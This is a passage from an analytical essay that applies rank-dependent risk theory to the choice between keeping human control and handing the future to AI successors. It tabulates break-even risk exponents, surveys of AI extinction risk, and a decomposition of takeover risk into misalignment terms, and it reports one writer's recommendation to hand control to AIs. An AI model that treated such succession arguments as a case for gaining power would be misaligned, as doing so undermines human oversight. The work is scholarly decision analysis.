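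Another objection applies to any method that combines several moral views in one calculation. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *Against Moral Hedging*, denies that values can be meaningfully compared between moral theories. Suppose one theory values the AI world at 0 and a modest human future at 10, while another values them at 30 and 10. With equal confidence in both theories, the AI world has the higher average, 15 to 10. But dividing the second theory's numbers by ten, to 3 and 1, leaves its ranking unchanged, and the human future then has the higher average, 5.5 to 1.5. Unless something fixes a common scale, the result depends on an arbitrary choice of units. This objection applies to the average value of 30 as much as to the separate futures, if the uncertainty behind them is moral.

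None of these objections applies to factual uncertainty about what AIs experience. The possibility of a suffering-filled future, which counts most against succession, mainly involves this factual uncertainty, because astronomical suffering is terrible on almost every moral view. The case for listing that possibility separately is therefore stronger than the case for separately listing futures in which AIs feel nothing but achieve a great deal.

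### AI worlds without experience

Nick Bostrom describes a possible, highly technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious and so nobody benefits. If only experience matters, this society is worth the same as a dead planet, so the base case counts it as an empty future.

In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) allow that an AI-populated world could have a higher value. They think humans have intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings, and propose building AI successors to preserve some of that value if a disaster such as runaway climate change or an incurable virus threatens humanity with extinction. The successors should be at least conscious or rational, and even those without consciousness could preserve human knowledge and skills, perhaps for extraterrestrials who reached Earth later.

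The commentary *AI Successors Worth Creating?* raises the possibility that humans might even survive as AIs that felt nothing, if a person's identity depends on continuity of memories, beliefs and desires, and unconscious systems can have all of these. The commentary doubts that such survival would be worth much. Few people would accept extra decades of life as a kind of sleepwalker, even one who became a brilliant pianist or finished an ambitious novel, if nobody, including them, would ever consciously enjoy the results. The commentary also doubts that there would be much value in a world where systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, advanced every field with no conscious observer. The case for successors would be much stronger if they were conscious.

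For a risk-avoidant person, consciousness has a drawback, since only conscious successors can suffer. Lavazza and Vilaça propose successors as a fallback, so the alternative is an empty world, not human control. If the successors in the earlier example were certain to be conscious, with flourishing and suffering in the same ratio of five to two, their world would have an expected utility of 42.9. At k = 2 its score would be only 2. A person with k above about 2.06 would score it below zero, and would rather leave behind unfeeling machines or nothing at all.

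### Displacing other life

A world of unfeeling AIs could also be worse than an empty one if it took space and materials that other beings would have used. The commentary cites Bostrom's argument that almost any superintelligent AI would try to acquire more and more computing resources. Such an AI might spread well beyond Earth, and could prevent new life from evolving or leave less room for any life that already exists elsewhere.

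Suppose this loss lowers the value of the no-experience world from 0 to −20, while the values of the flourishing and suffering-filled worlds already allow for whatever they displace. The no-experience world then counts against succession, as only the suffering-filled world did before. Succession's expected utility falls from 30 to 24, its score at k = 2 from −11 to −18.8, and the break-even exponent from 1.43 to about 1.27.

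Displacement is a loss only if the displaced lives would have been good on balance. Bentham's Bulldog notes that almost all sentient beings today are wild animals, which experience enormous amounts of both joy and suffering. Someone who thinks the suffering predominates might welcome machines that replaced these animals, and would then rank a world of unfeeling AIs above one left to nature. An expanding human civilization would displace other life too, so a fair comparison counts displacement equally for both options wherever they would spread equally far.

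### At a fraction of the value of human control

Some people who would rather keep humans in charge still think that an AI takeover would preserve part of the future's value. In online debates about delaying AI, one participant valued a universe run by AIs that had seized power at 10 to 30% of a human-run one, and a universe run by aliens at 50 to 90%. The figure for AIs was lower partly because a successful takeover would be evidence that their developers had failed to give them good values. Another participant, who was more sympathetic to AI, valued unaligned AIs built immediately at 15% of aligned ones. Both offered their numbers as rough judgments.

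A percentage of this kind is an average, which is enough to calculate expected utility but not REU. Suppose for now that a human-run future is worth 100 and that an AI-run future is said to have 20% of that value. Many different probability distributions over outcomes have an average of 20.

| What "20% of the value" could mean | Expected utility | REU at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A certain 20 | 20 | 20 |
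| 20% chance of 100, otherwise 0 | 20 | 4 |
| 60% chance of 100, otherwise −100 | 20 | −28 |

The first person expects AIs to waste most of the future's potential but do no great harm. The last thinks they will probably do as well as humans, but fears they might do something monstrous. If both report the same 20%, that number leaves out the difference between their views, which is the information a rank-dependent rule needs most.

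### Above human control

Bentham's Bulldog ranks an AI-run future above a human-run one only if the AIs are morally reflective. Bentham's Bulldog considers two other AI-run futures frightening or likely to waste most of the future's value: one in which AIs permanently enforce something close to present-day human values, and one in which nobody shapes the AIs' values and competition determines which values survive. A single average for "AI control" would combine these two futures with the one Bentham's Bulldog recommends.

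Bentham's Bulldog recommends handing control to AIs, and guesses that a successful handoff would lead to the best possible world if there are objective moral truths for the AIs to discover, and otherwise to a much less valuable compromise among reasonable moral views. Both would be better than the outcome the essay expects under human control, so a reader who accepts these guesses can still favor the handoff whether they average the values of the two worlds or rank the worlds separately. Risk aversion begins to matter once there is a chance that the AIs are misaligned.

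The essay's argument about digital minds depends more on averaging. Bentham's Bulldog argues that nearly all expected future welfare belongs to digital minds, even for someone who thinks they probably cannot be sentient, because there could be so many of them. Multiplying a small probability by an enormous population gives that result. Under REU with k = 2, however, a 5% chance that digital minds are sentient and happy gets a weight of 0.25% if theirs is the best future, while a 5% chance that they are sentient and miserable gets a weight of 9.75% if theirs is the worst. A risk-avoidant person who doubts that AIs can feel anything therefore has little reason to gamble on their happiness but strong reason to guard against their suffering.

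## How steep the risk function is, and what shape it has

Most of the worked figures so far use k = 2, which squares each probability. It is hard to tell from the formula whether that is mild or drastic caution. REU also doesn't require a power function. Other curves can give a coin toss the same weight but remote possibilities different weights, which can change the verdict on succession.

### What an exponent means in a choice

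Suppose a gamble pays either 100 units of something good, such as years of healthy life, or nothing, and each extra unit is worth as much as the last. For each exponent k, the table shows the guaranteed amount that would be just as good as the gamble. The last column shows the ratio of the weight on the worse half of the possibilities to the weight on the better half, which is 2^k − 1.

| Exponent k | 10% chance of 100 | 50% chance of 100 | 80% chance of 100 | Worse half against better half |
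|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 80 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 3.2 | 35 | 72 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 25 | 64 | 3 |
| 2.585 | 0.3 | 17 | 56 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 12.5 | 51 | 7 |

The middle columns support Pettigrew's view that an exponent of 1.5 is moderate, but it looks harsher in the first column. At k = 2, an 80% chance loses a fifth of its expected value, while a 10% chance loses nine-tenths.

When the exponent k is a whole number, the score also equals the average result of running the gamble k separate times and keeping only the worst outcome. *Time consistency of dynamic risk measures and dynamic performance measures* (Bielecki, Cialenco and Liu, 2023) derives this for financial risks. At k = 2, we can imagine two independent worlds that each hand power to AIs, and count only the worse one. In the base case, the worse world flourishes only if both do, which has a 25% chance, and it is full of suffering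 if either is, which has a 9.75% chance. With three worlds, the chances are 12.5% and 14.3%, and human control moves ahead, scoring 4.2 to 0.4.

### How much caution is reasonable

Buchak (2019) gives a rough upper limit on caution in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*. She thinks a reasonable person could care about the worse half of the possible outcomes five times as much as the better half, but not much more. The better half then gets a sixth of the weight, so r(0.5) = 1/6. For a power function r(p) = p^k, this means k = log₂ 6, or about 2.585.

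In the base case, someone at this limit still prefers succession, by 6.6 to 5.1. The break-even exponent of about 2.7 weights the worse half 5.5 times as much as the better half, slightly more than Buchak considers reasonable. The break-even point is close to her limit only by coincidence, because the figures are invented, and small changes to them could put it on either side.

The limit is also uncertain. Buchak calls her number "very speculative" and says it reflects far more caution than most people have. As partial support, she cites a 1993 study by Erik Nord, in which people making a hypothetical choice about medical outcomes gave roughly this much extra weight to the worse-off half of those affected. But that choice was about sharing benefits between people, and someone could favor the worse off without being equally cautious about risk.

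Buchak's examples of unreasonable caution don't settle the exponent either. In one, a person chooses between law, which is worth 1 if it works out, and music, which is worth 10. Buchak says that choosing law would be overcautious if the probability of success were 0.99 in law and 0.98 in music. With a power function p^k, the person prefers law only if k is above about 227, so the example rules out only extremely high values of k.

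Even a very cautious rule doesn't always favor the safer option. In Buchak's climate example, unrestricted emissions give future people a 5% chance of drastic warming, valued at −10,000, and a 95% chance of an outcome worth 500. Limiting emissions cuts the chance of warming to 1% but makes the other outcome worth 0. Expected utility slightly favors unrestricted emissions, but any exponent above about 1.2 favors the limits. The base case has the same 5% and 1% chances of disaster, yet its break-even exponent is more than twice as high. Warming is 20 times as bad as the industrial benefit is good, while the base case's suffering-filled future is only as bad as its flourishing one is good.

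Attitudes to risk also matter more when a gamble happens only once. Buchak compares a guaranteed $4 with a coin toss for $10 or nothing. People might reasonably disagree about a single toss, but if the choice were repeated many times, almost everyone would choose the tosses, which are nearly certain to average about $5 each. A permanent transfer of power cannot be repeated, so good and bad luck cannot even out.

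### Remote hopes and remote fears

Power functions treat the two ends of the ranking very differently. If the worst outcome has a small probability s, its weight is

1 − (1 − s)^k, or about k × s.

If the best outcome has a small probability p, its weight is p^k. At k = 2.585, a one-in-a-thousand chance of the worst outcome counts as about 2.6 in a thousand, while the same chance of the best outcome counts as about one in 57 million. The worst outcome's weight is never more than k times its probability, but the weight of an unlikely best outcome can be a tiny fraction of its probability.

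A power function is an odd choice for someone who opposes succession because even a tiny chance of astronomical suffering is too much, since it barely magnifies that chance. It makes a decision-maker cautious about remote possibilities almost entirely by giving almost no weight to the good ones.

The function r(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^a, with a between 0 and 1, does the reverse. It gives a worst outcome with probability s a weight of s^a, and a best outcome with a small probability p a weight of about a × p. With a = 0.63, it values an even chance of 100 at 35, just as the power function does at k = 1.5. But when the worst outcome has a probability of one in ten million, the power function gives it a weight of 1.5 in ten million, while this function gives it about 390 in ten million, roughly 260 times as much. The best outcome's weight is at least 63% of its probability, however small that probability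 is.

The two functions can support the same conclusion for opposite reasons. Pettigrew's preference for extinction at k = 1.5 also holds under the second function with a = 0.63. The power function produces this result by dividing the weight of the long happy future by more than 300, and the second function does so by multiplying the weight of the long miserable future by almost 400. If the chance of misery fell to one in a billion, the power function would favor survival at any realistic exponent, but the second function would still favor extinction for anyone who valued an even chance of 100 at less than about 32.

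We can't tell from choices at ordinary odds which function describes a person, so even all of someone's choices about coin tosses could leave open their attitude to a one-in-a-million catastrophe. In *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large under Rank-Dependent Utility* (Eeckhoudt and Laeven, 2015), the premium someone would pay to avoid a small risk depends partly on r″/r′, which measures how sharply the risk function bends at that point in the ranking. This measure is (k − 1)/p for p^k and (1 − a)/(1 − p) for the second function. Near p = 1, where the worst outcomes are, the first approaches k − 1 and the second grows without limit.

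In *Hedge Fund Performance*, Eberlein and Madan (2009) tested both functions and two combinations of them on the returns of several hundred hedge funds. They prefer the combinations, which magnify the largest losses without limit and shrink the largest gains toward zero.

A further possibility is a risk function with a sudden jump at certainty. It gives any probability below 1 a weight of λ × p, where λ is a fixed fraction, and gives certainty its full weight of 1. The score is then

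λ × expected utility + (1 − λ) × value of the worst possible outcome.

The worst outcome keeps its extra weight however unlikely it is, as long as it is possible. *Prudence and higher-order risk attitudes in the rank-dependent utility model* (Wang and Wu, 2025) gives an argument for this function based on prudence, economists' term for the attitude that leads people to save more when their future income is uncertain. Wang and Wu prove that a rank-dependent rule is consistent with the formal version of prudence only if it uses this function, with expected utility as the special case λ = 1, or considers only the worst outcome. Every power function with k above 1 is therefore inconsistent with prudence in this sense. Few people would judge a moral rule by a condition on saving behavior, but the result shows that there is no special reason to treat the power function as the natural choice.

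All these functions can be set to Buchak's limit, so that a 50% chance of 100 is worth about 17, but they still give different results in the base case.

| Risk function, with r(0.5) = 1/6 | Human control | AI succession | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| p^k, with k = 2.585 | 5.1 | 6.6 | Succession |
| 1 − (1 − p)^a, with a = 0.263 | −22.9 | −27.8 | Control |
| One of Eberlein and Madan's combinations | −3.4 | −7.6 | Control |
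| Jump at certainty, with λ = 1/3 | −61.0 | −51.0 | Succession |

In the last row, expected utility decides between the two options even though the function gives two-thirds of the weight to the worst outcome alone. This is because both options could lead to the suffering-filled future, so both receive the same penalty. Reducing succession's chance of suffering from 5% to 1%, by moving the difference to the empty world, would add only 1.3 to its score. Reducing human control's chance from 1% to zero in the same way would add 67. A person with this risk function therefore has much more reason to care whether an option makes astronomical suffering impossible than how unlikely it is otherwise.

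So "five to one" doesn't fully describe how cautious someone is. Buchak's full definition of the most cautious reasonable attitude takes the lowest reasonable value of r at every probability. Her suggested number fixes r only at 0.5, but the verdict here also depends on r at 0.95 and 0.99.

### What experiments find

The standard measurements fit neither of the two simple curves. In their 1992 study, Tversky and Kahneman also estimated how people weight probabilities. Their function is

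w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

*Optimal Investment with Transaction Costs under Cumulative Prospect Theory in Discrete Time* (2015) reports their estimates of γ as 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The table uses the estimate for gains and shows which power function gives the same weight.

| Chance of doing at least this well | Weight | Exponent that gives this weight |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91% | 9.2 |
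| 90% | 71% | 3.2 |
| 50% | 42% | 1.25 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.73 |
| 1% | 5.5% | 0.63 |

No single exponent describes this person's risk function, which rises steeply at both ends and is flatter in the middle. Economists call this shape an inverse S. Someone with this function is extremely cautious about losing something nearly certain, close to neutral about a coin toss, and eager for long shots. In Buchak's terms, they would give up expected value for both existential insurance and existential lottery tickets.

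The economist Drazen Prelec proposed another curve with this shape,

r(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α).

*Dual Moments and Risk Attitudes* (2016) uses this risk function with α = 0.65 and notes that the attitude to risk switches at a probability of about 37%, where the curve stops flattening and begins to steepen. With this function, the base case gives 19.0 for human control and 33.4 for succession. Tversky and Kahneman's curve for gains, applied to the whole ranking, gives 14.9 for human control and 22.5 for succession.

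Succession wins under both curves, but by much less than its 30.1 margin under expected utility. With Prelec's curve, the extra four percentage points of suffering count as nearly nine. The 10% chance of flourishing under human control counts as 18%, while the 50% chance under succession counts as only 45%. Magnifying small chances of very good futures helps the option that has only a small chance of one, which in the base case is human control.

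When the chance of the best future is much smaller, an inverse-S function makes hope dominate. Prelec's curve gives a one-in-100,000 chance of that future a weight of about 0.75%, or 750 times its probability. Someone who weights chances this way might accept a bad gamble because it includes a remote chance of utopia.

An inverse S can be combined with greater caution overall. *Reference-Dependent Utility Optimization for Goal-Oriented Communication Systems* (2026) describes a two-parameter version of Prelec's function,

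r(p) = exp(−γ × (−ln p)^θ),

which becomes the power function p^γ when θ = 1. If we keep θ at 0.65 and raise γ, human control catches up in the base case when γ reaches about 1.86. That person values an even chance of 100 at 23, so they are noticeably less cautious about coin tosses than someone at the power function's break-even point, who values it at 15.

We can't read a moral risk function directly off these measurements. Tversky and Kahneman's participants were choosing between sums of money, and such choices are informative only about probabilities far larger than one in a million. Buchak defends giving extra weight to bad outcomes, but she does not think all the ways people handle probabilities are rational. She agrees, for instance, that people are poor at estimating probabilities and that it is irrational to choose differently when only the description of a problem changes.

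### Caution without limit

As k grows, the power function puts more weight on each option's worst possible future. In the base case, human control scores −6.4 and succession −39.8 at k = 10. At k = 100, the scores are −63.4 and −99.4. Both scores approach −100 as k grows, but succession's does so faster because its chance of the suffering-filled future is larger. When k is large enough, the option with the smaller chance of the worst future scores higher, however good the other futures are.

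This progression ends with maximin, the rule that ranks options only by their worst possible outcome. Both options score −100 under maximin, so it ranks them equally. Buchak considers maximin unreasonable because it gives no weight to the chance of doing well.

With the function 1 − (1 − p)^a, human control can rank below succession even under extreme caution. As a approaches zero, the comparison depends increasingly on the size of each step up in value multiplied by the logarithm of the chance of falling short of it. Control ranks higher in the base case, where the flourishing future is worth 100, but if that future were worth more than about 300, succession would stay ahead however small a became.

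### Who sets the risk function

One view is that decision-makers may use their own attitude to risk, within reason. Buchak thinks they should defer to the attitudes of the people affected and, if they don't know these, assume the most cautious reasonable one. She compares this to a carpool driver who finds that the back seatbelts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to set off anyway, but not to fix the belts and arrive late. Since we can't ask future people, her principle requires a very cautious choice whenever a decision mainly affects them. Her argument is about climate policy and people living within the next 200 years or so, a much shorter period than the one at stake in succession.

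Pettigrew finds the principle too strict, because it would forbid a risk even if there were a one-in-a-million chance that the person affected would object. He suggests averaging the risk functions of everyone affected, with extra weight for the more cautious. REU is linear in r, so when people agree on the values and probabilities, the group's score is the weighted average of its members' scores. In the base case, if some members are risk-neutral and the rest have an exponent of 3, succession wins once the risk-neutral members have more than about 11% of the weight.

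Averaging also preserves the influence of unlikely good outcomes, since a risk-neutral member never discounts them. This is a problem for Pettigrew's own argument, because in his model, if everyone else had an exponent of 1.5, risk-neutral people with only about 1% of the weight would be enough to make survival better than extinction.

Mogensen objects that respecting people's attitudes to risk should mean finding out how each person would rate the gamble for themselves and then combining the ratings. Almost everyone in the distant future has no such rating, because they would exist in only some of the possible futures. Applying a cautious risk function to total welfare avoids this problem, but it can override a preference that everyone affected shares, so respect for their attitudes cannot justify it.

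## The thresholds at which the preference flips

In practice, someone with a settled attitude to risk needs to know how good the odds of succession must be before they prefer it to human control. This threshold is easiest to find when the result of human control is known.

### A sure modest future against a gamble

Suppose human control is certain to bring a modest future worth m. Succession brings a flourishing future worth F with probability q, and otherwise a bottom outcome worth b, which is less than m. The gamble has only one step, from b up to F, so

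REU(succession) = b + r(q) × (F − b).

Succession wins if this is greater than m, which means that

r(q) > (m − b) / (F − b).

The right-hand side is the modest future's height above the bottom of the scale, as a fraction of the distance from bottom to top. With r(p) = p^k, the chance of flourishing must exceed that fraction raised to the power 1/k. The table uses the base case's values, m = 10 and F = 100.

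| Bottom outcome | Position of the modest future | Required q at k = 1 | At k = 2 | At k = 2.585 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty world (0) | 0.10 | 10% | 32% | 41% |
| Suffering-filled (−100) | 0.55 | 55% | 74% | 79% |
| Far worse suffering (−1,000) | 0.92 | 92% | 96% | 97% |

The last column uses Buchak's rough limit on reasonable caution. If the worst possible result is an empty world, going from no caution to that limit raises the required chance from 10% to 41%. With no caution, replacing the empty world with a future worth −100 raises it from 10% to 55%. A risk-neutral person whose worst possible result is worth −1,000 needs a higher chance than someone at Buchak's limit whose worst possible result is worth −100.

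The reason is clearer from the chance of the bottom outcome that a person would accept, 1 − q. When the bottom is very deep, this is approximately

(F − m) / (k × (F − b)).

Doubling the exponent k halves the acceptable chance of the worst future, and so does doubling the difference in value between the best and worst futures. But Buchak's limit keeps k below about 2.6, while people's views of how bad the worst future is could easily differ by a factor of ten or more. A worse worst future can therefore change the threshold much more than a higher k can.

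We can also fix the odds and solve for the exponent, which gives

k = ln((m − b) / (F − b)) / ln q.

In one of Pettigrew's examples, a birdwatcher can either see 49 new species for certain or take an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The sure 49 is preferable at any exponent above 1.03, because 49 is almost halfway between none and 100.

The thresholds also depend on the value of the flourishing future. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for the faster economic growth they expect after an AI takeover. Their "takeover" can include people voluntarily giving up decision-making power, so their comparison is close to that between succession and human control. They use expected utility, but in their model extra consumption adds less utility the richer people already are.

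One of their settings makes utility equal to 1 − 1/C, where C is consumption as a multiple of subsistence, and gives extinction a utility of 0. Suppose, as a one-period illustration, that people now consume ten times subsistence. Their utility is 0.9 and can never exceed 1, so by the formula above, a planner would want at least a 90% chance of survival, however rich AI might make the survivors. With logarithmic utility, which has no ceiling, a hundredfold rise in consumption would triple utility, and any chance of survival above one in three would be enough.

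Growiec and Prettner prefer settings with a ceiling. Their planner would give up a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction and might choose not to develop the technology if some risk remained. But they assume that consumption never falls below subsistence, so nothing in their model is worse than extinction. Only the first row of the table has a counterpart in their model.

### How much suffering the base case allows

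Human control has no guaranteed result in the base case, where it carries a 1% chance of a suffering-filled future. Succession carries a 5% chance. Let s be a higher chance under succession, with the extra probability coming from the empty world. The two upper steps stay the same, so at k = 2 succession scores

−100 + 100 × (1 − s)^2 + 4.9 + 22.5.

Succession's score equals human control's score of 6.8 when s is about 11%. At k = 2.585 the threshold falls to 5.6%, only slightly above the 5% that the base case assumes. A risk-neutral person has no threshold, because succession would still lead by 22 to 16.9 even if all 25 percentage points of probability moved from the empty world to the suffering-filled one.

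We can do the same for the empty world, this time taking the extra probability from the flourishing future. In both cases, each percentage point moved lowers the expected utility of succession by one unit, because the probability shifts to an outcome worth 100 less.

| Exponent k | Chance of suffering at which control catches up (base case 5%) | Chance of an empty world at which control catches up (base case 25%) |
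|---|---|---|
| 1 | not reached | 55% |
| 2 | 11% | 37% |
| 2.585 | 5.6% | 27% |

At k = 2, the probability of an empty future under succession could rise by almost 12 percentage points before the preference flipped, but the probability of a suffering-filled future could rise by only about six, because the step up from suffering is lower in the ranking than the step up from emptiness.

If the suffering-filled future were worth −1,000, the thresholds for suffering would fall to 4.4% at k = 1, 1.9% at k = 2 and 1.4% at k = 2.585. Succession would then have to be almost as safe as human control, which has a 1% chance of suffering. If control's chance of suffering were 5% instead of 1%, and its chance of an empty world were correspondingly lower, the threshold at k = 2 and a value of −100 would rise from 11% to about 15%. Either way, succession's chance of suffering could be about ten percentage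 points higher than control's.

### When more caution favors succession again

Greater risk-avoidance does not always favor human control. In another invented example, the modest future is worth 50, and succession is less likely than control to end in astronomical suffering.

| Future | Value | Probability under human control | Probability under AI succession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering-filled | −100 | 5% | 2% |
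| Empty | 0 | 5% | 48% |
| Modest | 50 | 80% | 0% |
| Flourishing | 100 | 10% | 50% |

These figures might suit someone who thinks that humans will probably manage fairly well but could become tyrants or torment digital minds, and that AIs will either build something wonderful or leave behind nothing that can feel.

Succession has an expected utility of 48, compared with 45 for human control. Human control ranks higher for exponents from about 1.2 to about 8.7, and succession ranks higher again above that range. The next table shows how much each step adds to succession's lead.

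| Step | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering-filled to empty | +3.0 | +5.8 | +21.8 |
| Empty to modest | −20.0 | −28.0 | −17.4 |
| Modest to flourishing | +20.0 | +12.0 | +0.05 |
| Succession's lead | +3.0 | −10.2 | +4.5 |

As the exponent rises, the chance of flourishing loses its influence first. Control then benefits from its 90% chance of at least a modest future, compared with 50% under succession. At very high exponents, even a 90% chance gets little weight, so the result depends on the difference between a 98% and a 95% chance of avoiding the worst future.

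Under a power function, the option less likely to bring the worst future is preferred once k is large enough. If that option also has the higher expected utility, the preference flips an even number of times, possibly zero, as k rises from 1. If it doesn't, as in the base case, the preference flips an odd number of times.

An exponent of 8.7 is far beyond Buchak's limit. Someone with that exponent would trade an even chance of 100 units for a guaranteed quarter of a unit. In this example, people with reasonable attitudes to risk would therefore see only the first change in preference. If the suffering-filled future is worse, the second change happens at a lower exponent. When that future is worth −200, control is preferred only between about 1.5 and 5.1. At −300, succession is preferred at every exponent from 1 upwards, so people who think astronomical suffering is especially terrible have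 more reason to choose succession, whereas in the base case they have more reason to choose control.

### Break-even exponents for different rankings

The next table collects the main versions of the base case from earlier sections. Where a version has a break-even exponent, succession is preferred below it and human control above it.

| Change to the base case | Worst future | Break-even exponent | Ahead at k = 2.585 |
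|---|---|---|---|
| Modest and flourishing futures both worth −30, so the empty world is best | Suffering-filled | 1.3 | Control |
| Modest future worth 50 | Suffering-filled | 1.4 | Control |
| Empty world worth −100 and suffering-filled future −50 | Empty | 1.6 | Control |
| None | Suffering-filled | 2.7 | Succession |
| Higher neutral level, which takes 20 from every inhabited future | Suffering-filled | 3.1 | Succession |
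| Modest future worth −10 | Suffering-filled | 3.6 | Succession |
| 1% chance of suffering under both options | Suffering-filled | 4.5 | Succession |
| No suffering-filled future | Empty | 4.5 | Succession |
| Chance of suffering 5% under control and 1% under succession | Suffering-filled | none | Succession |
| Empty, modest and flourishing futures all worth 0 | Suffering-filled | none | Control |
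| AIs' idea of flourishing worth only −10 | Suffering-filled | none | Control |

In these figures, raising the value of an ordinary human future from 10 to 50 favors control more than making the empty world the worst result does, although much of the public argument is about catastrophe.

### What surveys and forecasts measure

The best-known figures come from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in which researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% across 1,321 answers. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

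In November, Kauk put the same question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is weak evidence about the risk because, as Kauk points out, the models have probably absorbed published human estimates. Of their explanations, 18% referred to sources such as surveys, experts or forecasters.

The researcher survey also asked about "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that three of the four versions of the questions about extinction or similar outcomes had medians of 5%, and the fourth had a median of 10%. A suffering-filled future would also be extremely bad, but the example directs attention to extinction, and a single percentage cannot show how much probability respondents gave to each.

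A newer survey, by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, ran in May and June 2026. It defined a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability of such a catastrophe as a result of AI:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
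| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The rapid scenario is more relevant to succession, but even there the 10% figure is not the chance of an empty world, because humanity could lose a tenth of its population, recover and stay in charge.

Other studies count smaller harms as catastrophes. *Prioritizing Risks from AI* describes a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer over several rounds, with 272 participants. Its definition of a catastrophe included more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or less tangible harm on the scale of a civilization. The experts thought that, if current practices continued, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A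 $100 billion loss, though serious, would hardly affect the ranking of long-run futures.

Forecasts of extinction tend to be lower than those of broader catastrophes. According to Growiec and Prettner, users of the forecasting site Metaculus in March 2026 put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with about three of those percentage points due to AI.

Individual estimates vary much more. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports estimates of 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and 10% to 25% from Amodei. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%. Hinton called such numbers wild guesses, and Scribner notes that "doom" means extinction to some people and the collapse of civilization or a loss of control to others. The estimate CBS News reports in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could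 kill all humans"* (2026) is much clearer because it refers specifically to human extinction.

*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that most of the national security experts the institute surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. The institute questioned 111 people for *AI and the Future of National Security*. Their answers concern a race between countries, in which the benefit is leadership, not a flourishing future, so they don't show how much risk the same people would accept from succession.

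### From a survey answer to a verdict

The researchers' median of 5% is well below the base case's thresholds for an empty world, which run from 27% to 55%. But the survey asked about human extinction or disempowerment, and these are different outcomes from an empty world. Human extinction need not leave the world empty, and disempowerment is an even worse match because a permanent loss of human power could be succession itself. A respondent who expects AIs to take over and govern well might give a high answer to the survey and still favor the handover. The comparison therefore doesn't show that succession passes easily for most respondents and fails for the most pessimistic.

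The surveys also ask for the chance that AI causes a disaster, whereas the thresholds need the chance of a disaster if succession happens. Growiec and Prettner make the difference easy to see by breaking the probability of doom into four parts:

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄].

Here p₁ is the chance that AI capable of replacing all human labor arrives, p₂ is the chance that it then takes over, and p₃ is the chance that its goals are misaligned from the start. If they are not, p₄ is the chance that the AI cannot correct its goals when they later turn out to be wrong. The part in square brackets is the chance of doom given a takeover.

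Growiec and Prettner choose illustrative numbers that roughly reproduce well-known estimates, but they warn that the numbers are not those of the people who made the estimates. Three of their scenarios have similar overall risks, but the last column, calculated from their numbers, shows how much the risks differ once AI has taken over.

| Scenario | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p(doom) | Doom given takeover |
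|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radically Agnostic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% | 75% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% | 65% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% | 19% |

Suppose doom means an empty world, every other takeover leads to a flourishing future, and human control guarantees a modest one. The chances of flourishing after a takeover are then 25%, 35% and 81%. The thresholds in the first table are 10% for a risk-neutral person, 32% at k = 2 and 41% at Buchak's limit. A 25% chance meets only the first threshold, 35% also just meets the second, and 81% meets all three. An 81% chance would still be enough in all three cases if doom meant a suffering-filled future worth −100. If that future were worth −1,000, 81% would be too low even for a risk-neutral person.

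People who give almost the same answer to a survey can be on opposite sides of the threshold, even if they have the same values and attitude to risk. Someone can report a low p(doom) because they expect AIs to rule well, which supports succession, or because they expect humans never to let AIs rule, which does not.

None of these surveys and forecasts gives a separate probability for a suffering-filled future, under either succession or human control. The closest figure for human control comes from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, in which the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. But an authoritarian country is far less bad than a future of astronomical suffering, and it may not stay authoritarian. At k = 2, with the worst future valued at −1,000, the base case's verdict depends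 on whether succession's chance of astronomical suffering is 1.5% or 2.5%. It would be hard to establish which is right even if surveys included the question.

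## Third options, waiting to learn, and value elsewhere in the universe

The thresholds so far assume that people choose between two arrangements, that they choose now, and that only our own future counts. But other arrangements may be possible, people may be able to wait for better evidence, and the universe may contain much value or suffering that doesn't depend on us.

### Options between control and succession

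In Pettigrew's model, a moderately risk-averse donor does best by hastening extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, object that the donor could instead work to prevent whatever might make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism or factory farming. They argue that, whatever one's attitude to risk, shifting a given amount of probability from miserable futures to middling or happy ones is better than shifting it to extinction. This follows because middling and happy futures rank above extinction.

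The size of the advantage depends on attitudes to risk. Suppose we could remove the 1% chance of a suffering-filled future that the base case assigns to human control.

| Where the 1% goes | Gain at k = 1 | Gain at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty world | 1.0 | 1.99 |
| Modest future | 1.1 | 2.17 |
| Flourishing future | 2.0 | 2.36 |

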